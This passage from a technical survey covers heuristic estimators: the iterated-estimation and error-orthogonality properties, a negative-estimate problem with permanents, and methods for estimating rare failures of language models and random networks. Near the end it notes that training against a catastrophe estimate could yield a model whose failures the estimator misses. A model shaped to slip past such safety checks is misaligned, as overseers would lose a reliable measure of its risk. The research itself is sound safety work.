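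A designer also has to decide which part of the system should handle a cherry-picked argument, such as a list of only the positive terms of a sum. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the estimator could accept the list as given, with a separate quality measure, such as surprise accounting, marking it as poor. Alternatively, the estimator itself could detect the selection. In the first case, a tester has to examine the estimator and the quality measure together.

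### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

The same 2024 work proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its main example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any argument, the estimator assigns equal probability to each value from 0 to 9 for every digit, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact value.

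The estimate fell by 12, but there was no reason at the start to expect a fall. If there had been, the estimator should have lowered the estimate immediately. Under the corresponding rule in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations, a person's expectation of their own later, better-informed expectation equals their current one.

The version for heuristic estimators is called iterated estimation. For every quantity Y, every set of arguments Π and every smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

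Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The outer estimator, given only Π′, estimates what the inner estimator would output given all of Π. For example, with no arguments, its estimate of its own output after receiving the proof about √101 should be 90.

A related property, error orthogonality, says that an estimate should already use everything that the estimator could infer from its arguments. For all quantities X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

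Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

Here Y − Ẽ(Y, Π) is the error in the estimate of Y. Suppose an estimator accepted the proof that the first digit is 5 but left its estimate of Y at 90. Before receiving the proof, it could calculate that its later error would have a covariance of 8.25 with the digit. Adding the digit minus 4.5 would improve the estimate, so the estimator would violate the property.

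The condition that Π contains the other two sets is necessary. If the outer estimator has the proof but the estimate of Y does not use it, the outer estimator can reasonably predict an error of 0.5.

These properties neither imply soundness nor follow from it. An estimator that always assigns probability 0 to some true sentence, and correctly predicts that it will do so, satisfies iterated estimation for that sentence but is unsound. The sound reasoner that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 violates iterated estimation if it can work out its own next answer.

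They also wouldn't stop the reasoner from losing money on π. Before a digit is computed, it gives 7 a probability of 1/2. Afterwards the probability will be 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 if it isn't, so its estimate of its later probability is also 1/2. Anyone who counts the sevens can predict the reasoner's errors, even though they are unpredictable by its own estimates.

The proposal has two other difficulties. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and returning its current estimate of Y, even if it handled other questions badly. It isn't known whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. The equations also always involve the estimator's own code, so they don't directly determine its answer to any simple question.

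### Measuring errors from outside

The same researchers therefore tried an objective version, called accuracy, which measures errors over a chosen distribution of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its error, multiplied by X, averages 0. If X is always 1, this means only that the estimates are right on average. The losing reasoner does not meet even this condition, since its estimates for sevens are too high by about 0.4 on average.

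Checking against other predictors can reveal subtler errors. Let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the estimate of Y is 3b. The error is 2a, which averages 0 and is independent of the estimate. But the average of 2a × a is 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the error.

Accuracy and respect for proofs turned out to conflict in a problem about permanents. The permanent of a 3 × 3 table of numbers is the sum of six products, one for each way of choosing three entries with one in each row and one in each column. Three simple estimates of the permanent use the presumption of independence in different ways. The row estimate is 6/27 times the product of the three row sums, the column estimate is 6/27 times the product of the three column sums, and the whole-table estimate is 6/729 times the cube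 of the total.

For tables of independent, normally distributed numbers, the linear combination of the row, column and whole-table estimates of the permanent that is accurate with respect to all three is about 0.87 × (row + column) − 0.30 × whole-table. For a table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are 0 and the whole-table estimate is about 0.008, so the combination gives about −0.002, even though a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

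Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids negative answers for such tables, but is not accurate. Another problem is to estimate the average product of correlated normal variables. There, finding an accurate linear combination of two partial estimates is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. For these reasons, the researchers rejected accuracy as a substitute and said they had no satisfactory formal version of the principle.

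Accuracy over a stated distribution of problems is still a useful test for someone who knows which problems a reasoner will be given, but it does not replace a requirement that covers every problem.

### Estimating rare failures of neural networks

Christiano and colleagues want heuristic estimators mainly for machine learning. A neural network may behave well on almost every input and fail badly on a few. Such inputs become more common when people look for them or when the network is used in a new setting. If failures have probability p, random sampling needs about 1/p inputs to find one. After N inputs without a failure, a tester can conclude only that p is probably below about 3/N. An estimator that analyses the network's internal calculations might do better than sampling. Developers could use it to check a finished network, or during training to make failures rarer.

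In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random input, including hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. As a stand-in for a failure, they chose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely continuation.

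The reference probabilities come from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The 256 tokens selected for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. The reference values are rough near one in a billion, where 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences.

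Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the target token is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is a million times as likely under the altered distribution, each occurrence gets a weight of one millionth. One version adjusted each position in the input separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find combinations of words that together made the target token more likely.

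The other two methods didn't search for inputs that produce the token. Quadratic logit decomposition, the one closest to a heuristic estimator, recorded the list of numbers inside the model just before its final step for each sampled input. It split each list into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

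Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than using the best single constant for every token, which is how Wu and Hilton represented ordinary sampling. The order was the same on four distributions they had set aside until the methods were final.

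The methods often returned exactly 0 for tokens that do occur, and the score is undefined at 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted formula that included an added constant. This constant keeps the estimates above 0, like the floor that makes a non-dogmatic reasoner trivially sound. It makes the scores usable but does not show that a method's calculations identified any way for the event to occur.

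Importance sampling performed best here, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton point out that the method would fail for a model that computed the hash function SHA-256. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, and so estimates their probability as zero. It also finds that the presumption of independence mainly leads to overestimates for rare events, because uncorrelated quantities can still be related. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². The paper proposes writing a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.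 A probability of one in 100 million might be split into four conditional probabilities of one in 100, each large enough to estimate by sampling.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the goal of outperforming random sampling, and it has since worked on simpler networks with random weights. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which is a timeliness requirement with random sampling as the benchmark. According to this principle, some method based on a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

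One result is the estimator from an earlier section, which handles multilayer perceptrons with random weights without ever running them. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its advantage over sampling is even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. At such a probability, N samples would give an estimate of 0 about 99% of the time, and otherwise one at least 100 times too high.

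The center also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another of a different width. The goal is still to extend the method to networks that have already been trained, which the researchers expect to be much harder. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and an estimator would have to account for it.

ARC's longer-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator must therefore stay accurate even for models selected for their low estimates. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding a model whose failures the estimator misses, so an estimator that is accurate for typical networks could be unreliable for the network this training produces.

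These tests measure accuracy on particular networks with a fixed amount of computation, and no opponent or defender presents further arguments, so they do not test soundness. Wu and Hilton's inputs also have a fixed length and a finite vocabulary, so a finite check can settle claims about them, and soundness is trivial for such claims. An estimator could be sound for these claims even if it initially reported a failure rate of zero for a model that fails once in every thousand runs.
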